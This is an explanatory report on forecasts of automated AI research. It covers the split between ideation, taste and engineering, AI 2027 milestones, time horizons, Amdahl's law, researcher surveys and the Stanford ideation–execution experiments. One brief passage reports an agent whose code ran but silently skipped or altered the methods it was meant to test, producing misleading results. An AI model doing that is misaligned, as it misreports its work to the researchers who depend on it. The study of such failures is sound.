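# Research ideation versus experimental engineering in forecasts of automated AI research

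## The two halves of AI research and the milestones forecast from them

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to develop better ones, by proposing training methods, writing the code to test them, running the tests and deciding what to try next. Forecasters care about it because if AI does a large share of this work, it could start a feedback loop in which each generation of models helps build the next, and progress might speed up a great deal. How much and how soon it speeds up depends on which parts of the work AI can do.

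Forecasts often divide AI research into two parts. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a technical supplement to the scenario AI 2027, separates experiment selection (thinking up experiments, ranking them and interpreting the results) from experiment implementation (coding, running and monitoring them). Selection involves two abilities. Research ideation is producing candidate questions, hypotheses and methods. Research taste is judging which of them deserve the effort, what the results mean and when to give up. Implementation is experimental engineering, the work of writing, running, debugging and scaling the code that tests an idea.

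### One project, from question to decision

Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, showed eight researchers a sample task that involved adding sparse attention to an existing model, training the model a little further and measuring how well it performed. Attention is the mechanism by which a language model relates each word of a text to the others. Standard attention compares every word with every other word, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the comparisons. Sparse attention skips most of them.

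The project starts with a question, such as whether a model can process long documents with less compute and no loss in performance. Choosing that question over all the others is strategic taste, the choice of problem. Next comes a hypothesis, perhaps that the model can process each word using only nearby words and a few distant ones, selected by a rule that takes little compute. Coming up with this hypothesis and five alternatives is ideation. Choosing among the six is tactical taste, the choice of how to approach the problem. Most of the experimental design is also tactical taste, including how small a model to start with, what to compare it against, and what result would count as failure.

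The engineering comes next. Someone rewrites the attention code, makes it run fast on the chips, fixes a crash on texts of certain lengths, launches the training runs and restarts one that failed overnight. When the runs finish, the sparse model turns out slightly worse than the standard one. Plotting the difference is still engineering, but it takes taste to decide whether the difference is noise, a bug or a real effect of skipping comparisons. The last step, deciding whether to scale the method up, change the rule or drop the method, also takes taste. Owen's interviewees described their work as a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result, so a real project repeats these steps many times.

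The two-way division is coarse. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks in six groups (Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze, Communicate). It divides work that requires taste more finely, because people disagree most about those tasks. Some forecasters don't use the two-way division. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, does not treat taste and software engineering as separate skills in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). As a result, its model forecasts when automation will happen but not how fast progress would go afterwards, which depends heavily on taste.

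Discussions of automated research also tend to conflate having an idea that looks novel, picking an idea that will work, and carrying it out. A reader can judge from a written proposal whether an idea is new, but not whether it will work. In a 2024 Stanford experiment, experts rated a language model's ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. This is evidence about ideation, but it doesn't show that the model could have picked the most successful idea from a set of proposals, let alone got the code to run.

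Execution also affects what researchers can learn about an idea. One of Owen's interviewees imagined asking an agent (a language model that acts through tools over many steps, for example by writing and running code) to test a published method. If the agent reported failure, it would be unclear whether the method didn't work or the agent had made a mistake. Weak engineering can make a good idea look bad, which is one reason it is difficult to measure either half alone.

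### Three meanings of "hard"

People who argue about which half machines will master first often call one of them hard without saying in what sense.

Few people have much research taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight current or former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best person rather than its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times faster, or 3.25 times when they counted only the choice of experiments. The figures are rough because the sample was small and the respondents were friends of the forecasters, but they describe a wide gap among people who had all passed a demanding hiring process.

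Engineering is hard in that it takes a lot of time. In Owen's interviews, researchers described coming up with hypotheses as vital but fairly quick, while coding and debugging took up much of everyone's time, even for senior people. The amount of time varied a lot. One researcher had spent at least a month on variants of sparse attention, while another put the sample task at "hours or days in a multi-month project".

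Neither fact shows what is difficult for a machine. Kokotajlo and Lifland invoke Moravec's paradox, the observation that skills people find effortless, such as seeing and walking, remained hard to automate long after computers had become good at chess. Partly for this reason, they gave a 15% chance that the first AI to master all research coding would already match or nearly match the best researchers at everything else. They mainly expected AI to master engineering first, because of how AI is trained rather than what people find difficult. Code is plentiful as training data, and a program either passes its tests or fails them, whereas it is harder to check whether a piece of research contributed anything to its field.

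That argument supports a narrower prediction than "engineering before taste", namely that machines should do well at any task whose result can be scored automatically, for example by training speed or test accuracy. Such tasks include some judgments about experiments but not all engineering.

### The milestones

Forecasters have based named milestones on this division. In *Timelines Forecast*, another supplement to AI 2027, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) predicted the arrival of a superhuman coder. They defined this as an AI that can do any coding task in AI research that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The definition explicitly excludes ideation and prioritization. The superhuman AI researcher, which can do the whole job, including those two tasks, arrives at the same time or later.

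In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, changed its main coding milestone. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) instead forecasts an automated coder, which its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes as the point where an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This milestone is easier to reach than the earlier one because it doesn't require superhuman speed and numbers. The group loosened its definition of the superhuman AI researcher in the same way but kept the name.

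| Milestone | Work it covers | Standard it must meet | Share of the company's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (April 2025) | Coding for AI research | 30 times as many agents as the company has research engineers, each finishing tasks 30 times faster than its best engineer | 5% |
| Automated coder (December 2025) | Coding for AI research | AI alone is as productive as the company's human coders would be without AI | 5% |
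| Superhuman AI researcher (April 2025) | All AI research | The best researcher's job, 30 times faster and with 30 times as many agents | 5% |
| Superhuman AI researcher (December 2025) | All AI research | Taste equal to that of a staff made up entirely of top researchers, plus the abilities of an automated coder | 1%, with 5% for the coding |

A forecast date can move earlier because the milestone has been redefined as something easier to reach, so anyone comparing a forecast made in early 2025 with one made in 2026 has to check the definitions first.

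### Time horizon

To judge how near the coding milestones are, forecasters have leaned on a measure that Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* sets out the calculation. For each model, one fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time *t*:

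$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - b\log t)}}$$

The horizon is the value of *t* at which the curve crosses one half, that is, where *a* = *b* log *t*. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 model had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the best models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

A horizon of 110 minutes refers to tasks that take a human 110 minutes, not to how long the model works. The figure also depends on the required success rate. Lifland and Jurkovic, who required 80% reliability, started their forecast from a horizon of 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025.

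The larger problem for forecasts of research is what the tasks leave out. Epoch AI contrasts finetuning a small model with coordinating five projects at once across a million lines of code, with no clear measure of success. A rising time horizon is good evidence of progress in engineering, but it is evidence of progress in research taste only if we assume the two improve together.

No one knows what horizon an automated coder needs, either. Working on the same forecast, Lifland gave a median requirement of ten years for the superhuman coder, and Jurkovic gave six weeks. On the interpretation AI Futures Project considers natural, a model has horizon X if a company does better to hire a human for coding tasks much longer than X and to use the model for tasks much shorter than X. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length would then have an infinite horizon, which a trend of steady doubling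 never reaches. By 2026 AI Futures Project had come to prefer coding uplift to horizon. Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers, and it is harder to measure.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose the engineering half does become automatic. How much faster does research go? The standard tool for this question comes from computer design, where Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that speeding up one part of a job helps only as far as that part fills the job. If a part takes up a fraction *p* of the time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes faster by

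$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If engineering takes 70% of a project's time and becomes instant, the other 30% remains, so the project runs at most 3.3 times faster. If engineering takes 90%, the limit is ten times. Making engineering a hundred times faster already gives speedups of 3.26 and 9.2, so further improvements in coding add almost nothing. The gain depends far more on engineering's share of the time than on how fast it becomes, and Owen's interviewees disagreed about that share. One estimated that a model able to do the sparse-attention task would automate 60% of their working time, which would limit the speedup to 2.5 times. Another saw the task as a matter of hours or days in a project of several months, which would make the gain a few percent.

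The unautomated part of research therefore matters a great deal to a forecast. If engineering were instant in the sparse-attention project, people would still have to choose the variant and interpret the plots, and the chips would still take hours to train the models. Those hours belong to neither half of research. They depend on experiment compute, the computing power available for research experiments, which coders cannot create by writing code. Kokotajlo and Lifland accept this limit for their superhuman coder, which they guess would speed up coding about a hundredfold and research as a whole about fivefold. By Amdahl's formula alone, a fivefold gain would require coding to fill about 81% of the time. They instead reach their figure by supposing that faster coding would also change the experiments, with more checking for bugs beforehand and smaller runs where those suffice.

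Amdahl's law assumes that the work stays the same and only gets done faster, but better research taste changes which work gets done. An AI that chose experiments twice as informative would double the pace of discovery even if no step took less time. Kokotajlo and Lifland use this argument to answer critics who cite the law against very fast progress. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* argues that this answer oversimplifies research, which includes cleaning data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and much else, and that progress is not a simple product of how well each task goes. It adds that choosing better experiments is an advanced skill that AI will likely acquire well after coding, so it could not make up for bottlenecks early on.

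In the comments, the author conceded that the objection rested largely on a misreading of the milestones. A later exchange, *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, explains the other reading, in which each milestone refers to the AI's weakest relevant skill. A superhuman AI researcher must then match the best people at every research task, including those that are hard to automate, so once it exists no task has to wait for a human. But the hard tasks delay the milestone itself, so this reading protects the forecast of rapid progress after the milestone but makes the milestone's date harder to defend.

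The half of AI research that most limits automation has changed. In 2024 and 2025 it appeared to be execution, because models wrote ideas that experts judged novel but faltered in long experimental work. By 2026 agents were completing the engineering of whole projects and failing mainly on judgment. The exception was tasks with checkable answers, where Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in taste, according to preliminary results from P-Zero Research cited by AI Futures Project. A result about what AI can or cannot do in research therefore means little without its date, and a 2024 forecast that treats engineering as the obstacle may have been right about the models its author knew.

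## What AI researchers said would be hard to automate

David Owen's interviews for Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, are the fullest record of what researchers expected in 2024. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) spoke to eight people for about an hour each. Four had helped develop large language models, at leading companies or on leading open-source projects. The others worked on new architectures and algorithms, on improving models after their main training, or on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

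Owen asked the researchers open questions about their daily work and what AI might take over in the next five years. He then showed them two tasks that evaluators were developing for AI agents, both too hard for the AI systems of the time. One was the sparse-attention project described above. The other involved a bug in code for CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips. CUDA programs can place operations in several queues, called streams, which run at the same time. If an operation in one stream reads a result before another stream has finished writing it, the program goes wrong, sometimes only intermittently.

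### Agreement on the order, disagreement on the pace

All eight researchers expected automation over the next five years to focus on implementation, such as coding and debugging, rather than on creating hypotheses or analyzing results. They thought this would matter because engineering took so much of their time. One estimated that they spent about 70% of their coding time debugging.

The eight researchers disagreed about how far automation would go. Two expected agents that could take a plain-language description of an experiment, write the code and run the experiment. Four expected better assistants that would fully automate few tasks. The remaining two expected modest help with routine programming, and one of the eight called a productivity gain of 20 to 50% "pretty optimistic". Most stressed that they had little confidence in their forecasts.

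Owen found that six of the eight researchers said an agent able to do one or both of the sample tasks would automate a substantial share of their work, in some cases half their hours or more. The other two thought that even an agent that could do the tasks would save little time. Six of the eight, including these two, doubted that AI would reach that level soon, while the remaining two expected such agents within five years. Four researchers therefore thought such agents would change their work a great deal but would not arrive soon.

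The pessimists may therefore have expected the same AI capabilities as the others but disagreed about how valuable they would be. One interviewee argued that writing the code yourself is part of doing good research, because you see every decision in it and can later trace a strange result back to one of them. On this view, researchers who delegate the engineering lose some of the understanding they need to interpret the results. Three people worried that agents might use a lot of computing power that a company would rather use for experiments and larger models.

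### The obstacles they named

Owen's interviewees named five main obstacles to automating their work. He recorded how many interviewees raised each one and how many of those interviewees expected substantial improvement within five years.

| Obstacle | Example from the interviews | Raised by | Of these, expected substantial improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The ambiguous report of a failed method, described earlier | 4 | 2 |
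| Open-ended planning | Raise a model's score from 75% to 80% by whatever means work | 4 | 2 |
| Long-context reasoning | Make use of an entire code repository, beyond merely being able to read it in | 3 | 1 |
| Deep reasoning | Find an abstraction that suits both the research and the chips it runs on | 2 | 0 |
| Novelty | Devise training methods that work only at very large scale | 2 | 0 |

The two most common complaints apply to engineering as much as to ideas. An agent saves no time if a person has to check everything it produces and checking takes as long as doing the work. One interviewee said that AI-written code already caused errors that took time to fix, and that a human engineer could explain the intention behind a piece of code better than a model could. Fewer people mentioned deep reasoning and novelty (two for each), which bear more directly on research ideation. None of them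 expected much progress in these areas, which is weak evidence that these obstacles looked more lasting.

Novelty was a problem for engineering too, because much of the knowledge needed to keep a large computing cluster running never appears in research papers, leaving models little of it to learn from. For such reasons, Owen classed only some engineering as easier to automate (writing prototypes, debugging and monitoring training runs) and only some judgment as harder (high-level planning and analyzing results). He left three kinds of work as unclear: making code run efficiently, organizing training across many machines, and planning experiments in detail. Detailed planning is close to what the previous section called tactical taste. Interviewees disagreed about how formulaic it is, and senior researchers already delegate some of it to juniors.

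### What a survey of 2,778 researchers found

Eight interviews can show how researchers reason but not how common each view is. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. The survey ran in October 2023, and about 15% of those contacted responded, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Some respondents estimated when four jobs would become fully automatable: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. A job counted as fully automatable once unaided machines could do it better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone used them for it.

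Respondents expected AI researcher to be the last of the four occupations to be automated. In the 2025 version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues also place it after all 39 of the survey's individual tasks, the latest of which respondents expected in about 2050.

Three of those tasks belong to AI research. Respondents gave at least even odds that by 2028 an AI could download an open-source language model and fine-tune it to do better on a benchmark chosen in advance. They gave even odds that AI could replicate a published machine-learning study by about 2035, and that it could run a study and write it up to the standard of a leading conference by about 2042. Someone else supplies the research question in that last task, so choosing the problem is included only in the job as a whole. This order is consistent with the view that engineering will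 be automated before judgment, but also with respondents simply thinking that bigger tasks take longer to automate.

The forecast date for automating an AI researcher's whole job depends heavily on the survey's wording. Respondents gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, while a different group, asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, gave even odds by 2116. The question about AI researchers was in the occupations part of the survey, and its date fell after 2047. Together, the answers have the impossible implication that machines will outperform people at every task before they can do AI research.

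The forecasts also depended on the form of the answer. People who named the year by which they would give the every-task milestone a 50% chance put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. Nobody knows which format gives better forecasts.

AI Impacts reported that the forecast date for automating AI researchers moved a quarter of a century closer between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. Among respondents who named years, the shift was about 22 years, with a confidence interval of roughly 9 to 35, while the date for truck drivers barely moved. One version of the question about AI researchers was also the most skipped in the survey, with about one in ten people leaving it blank. The survey is good evidence that researchers expected their own job to be among the last automated, but poor evidence for any particular year. The researchers may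 also have been biased in favor of their own job.

### Do researchers rank taste as the hardest part?

Neither Owen nor the AI Impacts survey team asked anyone to rank the parts of research by how hard they would be to automate, though writers on automated research often say that researchers consider taste the hardest. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records), but they asked how much AI progress would accelerate in several hypothetical cases, not which parts of research would be hardest to automate.

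Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seventeen described a path on which AI first gets better at programming, then works more autonomously and eventually makes discoveries. Fifteen distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and they "often" expected ideas to be harder for AI, though the paper gives no count.

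It also groups abilities that this report separates. Some interviewees mentioned creativity, which is closer to ideation, and others mentioned research taste. Only two explicitly said the bottleneck is telling good ideas from bad ones, reasoning that AI can already produce many ideas. This is the study's clearest statement that taste, rather than ideation, is hard to automate.

A PhD student in the study argued that coming up with valuable research ideas would be hard to automate. Most ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, but models tend to learn what is typical of their training data. Experts with decades of experience also struggle to recognize the valuable ideas in advance, so it is hard to collect examples that would teach a model to do so. Yet the same student expected that within one or two years AI would find ways to make the main phase of model training significantly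 more efficient.

The agreement about the order of automation may partly reflect AI 2027, a scenario in which AI first carries out research tasks under human direction and later pursues its own research agendas. The interviewers asked participants whether they had read it and summarized it for those who hadn't, so some may have been repeating what they had just heard. Owen's eight interviews don't settle the matter, but they were published before AI 2027, and all eight interviewees expected implementation to be automated first.

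The evidence supports a narrower claim than the common one. Researchers generally expected AI to automate coding before it automated choosing problems and interpreting results. If they had measured difficulty by time, Owen's interviewees would have called engineering the hard part. The PhD student's point about experts concerns a skill that is rare among humans, and only the argument about training data directly concerns machines.

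### What has happened since 2024

The expected order of automation has held so far, with agents in 2026 failing mainly on judgment. Zitong Yang told *Der Spiegel* (2026) in June that people still decide which part of the code AI should improve and that AI is not yet good enough at evaluating its own results. Yang had recently defended a Stanford dissertation on self-improving AI and was about to join OpenAI.

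Most of Owen's interviewees underestimated the pace of automation. Their five-year window runs until 2029, but agents that could implement and run experiments arrived within about two years. The two interviewees Owen classed as extremely optimistic came closest. The four in the middle, who expected better assistants but little full automation, were too cautious. The two pessimists are harder to judge because they doubted how much time such agents would save, and an agent can pass a test without saving researchers much time.

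Raising a model's score from 75% to 80%, one of the supposedly harder tasks, has also turned out to be easier to automate than it looked. The interviewee who wanted an agent to do this thought it would be harder because the agent would have to decide what to change. But because the task comes with a score, an agent can make up for weak judgment by trying many changes and keeping the ones that help. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) describes a setup by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent edits code, trains a model, decides whether to keep the change and starts again. This is similar to the fine-tuning task in the AI Impacts survey, and it came about two years before the survey's forecast of 2028.

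Progress on writing research papers is less clear. Field also notes that the AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana, has produced papers that passed peer review at a workshop. The survey's task was harder because it required a paper good enough for a leading conference, which respondents expected AI to produce in about 2042. In 2026, researchers gave agents open questions from unpublished conference submissions, but the resulting papers did not make enough progress to be worth accepting.

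## The Stanford experiments on machine-generated research ideas

Two of Owen's interviewees expected AI to make little progress on novelty within five years. In the same year, a Stanford team reported that experts already rated a language model's ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. A year later, the team had people carry out a sample of the ideas, and the machine ideas no longer rated higher than the human ones.

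### Ideas from experts and from a model

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) describes the first experiment, which was limited to prompting research in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. Prompting research tries to get better answers from an existing model by changing its instructions. The team chose it because they wanted ideas that people could later carry out, and prompting projects need little computing power. The ideas covered seven topics, including factual accuracy, coding and social bias.

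The 49 experts who wrote ideas were mostly PhD students. Each chose a topic and had ten days to write one proposal, for $300 and a chance at a $1,000 bonus. They spent an average of 5.5 hours writing. The researchers matched each human proposal with a machine proposal on the same topic, so neither side could gain from more fashionable subjects. All the proposals followed the same template, with a problem, a method, a step-by-step experiment plan and a fallback plan. A language model then rewrote them in one style, and Si checked that the human ideas had kept their content. In a small trial, experts did no better than chance at telling the rewritten machine ideas from the human ones.

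The experiment compared three sets of 49 ideas: human ideas, the machine ideas that the system ranked highest, and machine ideas that Si picked by hand. The third set was meant to estimate how well machine ideas could score with a better selector. Only 17 of Si's picks were also in the system's set. Seventy-nine reviewers, who did not know where any idea came from, wrote 298 reviews and scored each idea from 1 to 10.

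| Average score | Human ideas | Machine ideas, ranked by the system | Machine ideas, picked by Si |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The machine ideas' lead in novelty was statistically significant whether the researchers counted each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. The other differences are less robust. For example, the lead in excitement for the system's top-ranked ideas is no longer significant when each idea counts as one data point. The machine ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

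Reviewers' overall scores closely followed their scores for excitement (a correlation of 0.85) and novelty (0.73) and had almost no relation to feasibility (0.10). Reviewers also disagreed a lot. When Si and colleagues split them into two halves, the halves agreed 56% of the time on which ideas belonged in the top or bottom quarter, compared with 50% for guessing. The same measure gives 66% for reviewers of finished papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The average novelty scores are still informative because errors in individual reviews partly cancel out, but a single idea's score is not very reliable.

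### Four thousand drafts, two hundred ideas

The system behind the machine ideas was simple. It used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, and worked in three stages.

For each topic, the system collected up to 120 related papers and then generated 4,000 short ideas, far more than were needed. Each request to the model included ten of the papers, some examples of good ideas, and the titles of the ideas it had already proposed, with an instruction not to repeat them.

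Next it removed duplicates. A second, small model turned each idea into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. The similarity of two ideas *u* and *v* is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

$$\text{sim}(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The system treated an idea as a duplicate if its similarity to an earlier one exceeded 0.8. About 200 of the 4,000 ideas (5%) were distinct. Although the model was told to avoid repeats, the number of distinct ideas leveled off as it generated more, so continuing would mostly have produced duplicates.

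The system expanded the surviving ideas into full proposals and, in the last stage, ranked them in a five-round tournament. In each round, the model compared pairs of proposals with similar scores and gave a point to the one it preferred. The researchers had first tested the model on pairs of past conference submissions, one accepted and one rejected, and it picked the accepted one 71% of the time. On the ideas in the experiment, it agreed with the human reviewers only 53% of the time, barely better than guessing.

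The system generated about 1,400 distinct ideas, 200 for each of seven topics, so the 49 machine ideas in each condition were the top 3 or 4% of its output. The 49 experts wrote one idea each. Thirty-seven of them thought of it on the spot, and on average the experts placed their idea in the top 43% of their own past ideas. The experiment therefore compared a model's selected ideas with fairly ordinary ideas from experts. That is a reasonable test of what such a system can deliver, since it can generate many drafts easily, but it doesn't show that the model could beat experts at their best. Si and colleagues acknowledged this and planned a comparison with papers accepted at a major conference.

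### Carrying out 43 of the ideas

For the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited researchers to turn the ideas into finished projects. The team assigned each participant a random idea on a topic the participant had said they knew, without revealing its source. Participants had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper. Of the 66 people who started, 43 finished, 24 with machine ideas and 19 with human ones. One participant left because the idea was too vague to carry out, and the others left for personal reasons. Those who finished spent about 100 hours on average.

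Then 58 reviewers, again without knowing the source of the ideas, read the papers and code and wrote 181 reviews. The team compared the scores in these reviews with those the same ideas had received as proposals. The ideation-execution gap is the drop from the proposal scores to the later ones.

| Rating | Machine ideas: proposal → project | Change | Human ideas: proposal → project | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
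| Novelty | 5.78 → 4.73 | −1.05 | 4.91 → 4.90 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | 5.65 → 3.90 | −1.76 | 4.40 → 4.48 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 → 4.13 | −1.88 | 4.83 → 4.78 | −0.05 |
| Overall | 5.38 → 3.41 | −1.98 | 4.60 → 3.97 | −0.63 |

The machine ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' on all four ratings. Their final scores were also lower on all four, but none of these differences is significant when each idea counts as one data point. When each review counts separately, the human ideas score significantly higher on excitement, effectiveness and overall quality, but not on novelty. Counting this way overstates the evidence, because four or five reviews of the same project are not independent. The experiment shows that the machine ideas lost their lead, but it does not establish that the human ideas were better in the end.

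### One idea from proposal to result

One of the machine ideas that the team published in full, "Differential Confidence Mapping", addresses overconfidence in language models, which often report high confidence in wrong answers. It proposes giving a model pairs of questions, such as one about the capital of France and one about the country's third-largest city, and asking which it is more confident of answering correctly. Many such comparisons would produce a map of the subjects on which the model is more or less confident, which could then be used to correct the confidence it reports on new questions.

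Reviewers gave the proposal 6.0 for novelty, 6.0 for excitement, 5.0 for expected effectiveness and 5.3 overall. The plan named the question sets, the comparison methods and the measures of success, but its description of the step on which everything depended was little more than "Develop a method to use the confidence map for calibrating new queries".

The researcher who received the idea had to fill that in. After building the map from GPT-4o's answers, they corrected the model's reported confidence as follows:

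$$c_{\text{corrected}} = c_{\text{reported}} - e^{-\alpha d}$$

Here *d* is the distance on the map between the new question and the nearest known one, and *α* controls how quickly the correction fades with distance. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, then converted the result into a probability of being right. One comparison method applied the same regression directly to the reported confidence, so the two methods differed only in the subtracted term. The researcher got the best results with *α* at 1,000 or 1,100. At these values the correction is less than 0.01 for any distance above 0.005, which may be why the two methods often performed so similarly.

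With *α* at 1,100, both methods reached an accuracy of 81.4%. The average mismatch between confidence and accuracy was 0.006 for the new method and 0.004 for the simple one. The new method did better on a test in which the model answers only the questions it is most confident about, scoring 0.8 against 0.5. A third method, which involved asking the model each question several times and measuring how often its answers agreed, had a larger mismatch, 0.019, but scored 0.7 on that test. With *α* at 1,000, the new method scored 0.6 on the test, below the third method.

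After reading the paper, reviewers raised the novelty score slightly, to 6.3, but cut excitement to 3.5, and effectiveness and the overall score to 2.3 each. The idea hardly worked. A different formula might have worked better, so the result doesn't settle whether the idea was good, but the formula was necessary because the proposal was vague.

Some ideas did better than their proposals suggested. One human-written proposal described a system of several model instances that would keep a chatbot from revealing dangerous knowledge. Reviewers had given it 4.0 for expected effectiveness, and after seeing the results they gave it 7.0.

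### Why the ratings fell

People carried out all 43 projects, so the fall doesn't measure how well models write code or run experiments. They also don't seem to have treated the machine ideas worse. Reviewers rated the two groups of projects almost equally for faithfulness to the original idea (6.42 out of 10 for machine ideas and 6.48 for human ones) and for code quality (3.58 out of 5 for both). The people with machine ideas spent fewer hours on them (94, compared with 113 for human ideas) but said they knew their topics slightly better.

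That leaves two main explanations, which can both be true. The machine ideas may have had weaknesses that don't show in a proposal, and reviewers may be poor at judging ideas that nobody has tried.

There is good evidence for the second. Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that a proposal would make a solid paper assuming "the experiments are successful and thorough". Reviewers of the finished projects could see the results, which led them to notice missing comparisons and high computing requirements that the earlier reviewers had rarely mentioned. The correlation between overall scores before and after execution was −0.09 for the machine ideas and 0.16 for the human ideas. These figures are imprecise because there were so few projects, but they give no sign that a high score for a proposal predicted a good project.

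*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) reports a later experiment on the same problem. It compared ideas that researchers had carried out with rewritten versions that nobody had tested. A judge who saw only the text preferred the untested version in 10 of 26 pairs.

Poor judgment by reviewers cannot be the whole explanation, however, because it would have affected human ideas too, and their scores barely fell except in the overall rating. The machine proposals seem to have received higher scores than they deserved. Reviewers of the 2024 proposals had already complained that machine ideas were vague about implementation, used unsuitable datasets and relied on unrealistic assumptions. Human ideas tended to be less daring but closer to methods known to work. Similar problems appeared in the follow-up. One machine proposal called for a dataset that didn't exist. Another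 was praised for including a study with native speakers of several languages, but the person carrying out the project replaced the study with automatic scoring to save time and money.

For forecasting, the gap is evidence about ideation and research taste. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could write proposals that experts found original, but neither its own ranking nor the experts' scores reliably predicted which would work. The evidence on engineering is separate and much more limited. In 2024 Si and colleagues also had an agent try to carry out the ideas. Its code ran, but it often skipped or changed steps in the methods it was supposed to test, so the researchers considered its results misleading and left execution to people.

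### Sample size, scope and the age of the model

Si and colleagues acknowledge that 43 projects is a small sample. It was large enough to detect a difference in how far the two groups' scores fell, because each idea's final score was compared with its own earlier score, but too small to establish which group had the higher final scores.

Chance may also have enlarged the gap. As proposals, the 24 machine ideas that people completed had averaged 6.0 for expected effectiveness, compared with about 5.5 for the full sets of 49. The 19 human ideas had averaged 4.8, compared with 5.1 for all 49. When a sample has unusually high scores, some of them are probably too generous, and a second round of reviews will tend to lower them. Unusually low scores will tend to rise for the same reason. If both groups had merely returned to the averages of the full sets, the machine ideas would have lost about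 0.5 points and the human ideas would have gained about 0.3. That would account for about 0.8 points of the 1.8-point difference between the two falls in effectiveness, so more than half of the difference would remain.

The changes participants made during execution are another possible cause. Si and colleagues prohibited substantial changes to the proposed methods but allowed changes to the experiments, such as using newer models or more suitable datasets. They counted an average of 3.1 changes per machine idea and 2.9 per human idea. The most worrying changes were in six machine projects, where participants replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one. Removing those projects changed the fall in the machine ideas' overall score from 1.98 points to 2.01, so the replaced evaluations do not explain the gap.

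The restriction to prompting is a harder objection to answer. The team chose it so that people could finish the projects within three months, and they say the results may not carry over to research that involves training large models or collecting a lot of data. It's unclear in which direction the results would differ. Prompting ideas take few resources to test, so a researcher can tolerate many failures. At an AI company, where testing an idea can take a large share of the available computing power, the same rate of failure would waste far more.

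Gupta and Pruthi (2025) raised a separate objection, about the novelty scores, in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*. They asked 13 experts to assume that machine-written research was copied and to look for the source. The experts checked 50 documents, including 36 new proposals written with the Stanford system's code. In 24% of the documents, they found that the method closely matched earlier work or borrowed much of it without credit, and the researchers who did the earlier work agreed. These documents included two of the four machine proposals that Si and colleagues had published as examples. The Stanford system's own check for copying removed only about 1% of proposals.

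Reviewers who spent half an hour on a proposal could easily have missed such overlaps, so some of the machine ideas' lead in novelty was probably undeserved. It's hard to say how much, because Gupta and Pruthi did not ask their experts to check human proposals for overlaps as thoroughly. Human researchers also reinvent existing methods, and reviewers in the 2024 experiment criticized several human ideas for being small changes to known techniques.

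The most obvious limitation is the model, which was more than two years old by late 2026. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) tested six newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The models could read research published up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the study compared with papers that human researchers published in 2026. The models often took up the same problems as the human researchers but rarely arrived at the same methods. Expert reviewers, who didn't know which were which, found that the machine proposals were closest to the papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success. Proposals that resembled no human paper did worst, which is evidence against the idea that they were good ideas humans had overlooked.

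This suggests that the weakness did not disappear with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But several of the models were small and inexpensive, and published papers are a tougher comparison than proposals written in ten days. Nobody carried out the machine proposals either, so their expected success is open to the same doubts as the scores from 2024.

### A narrower range than published research

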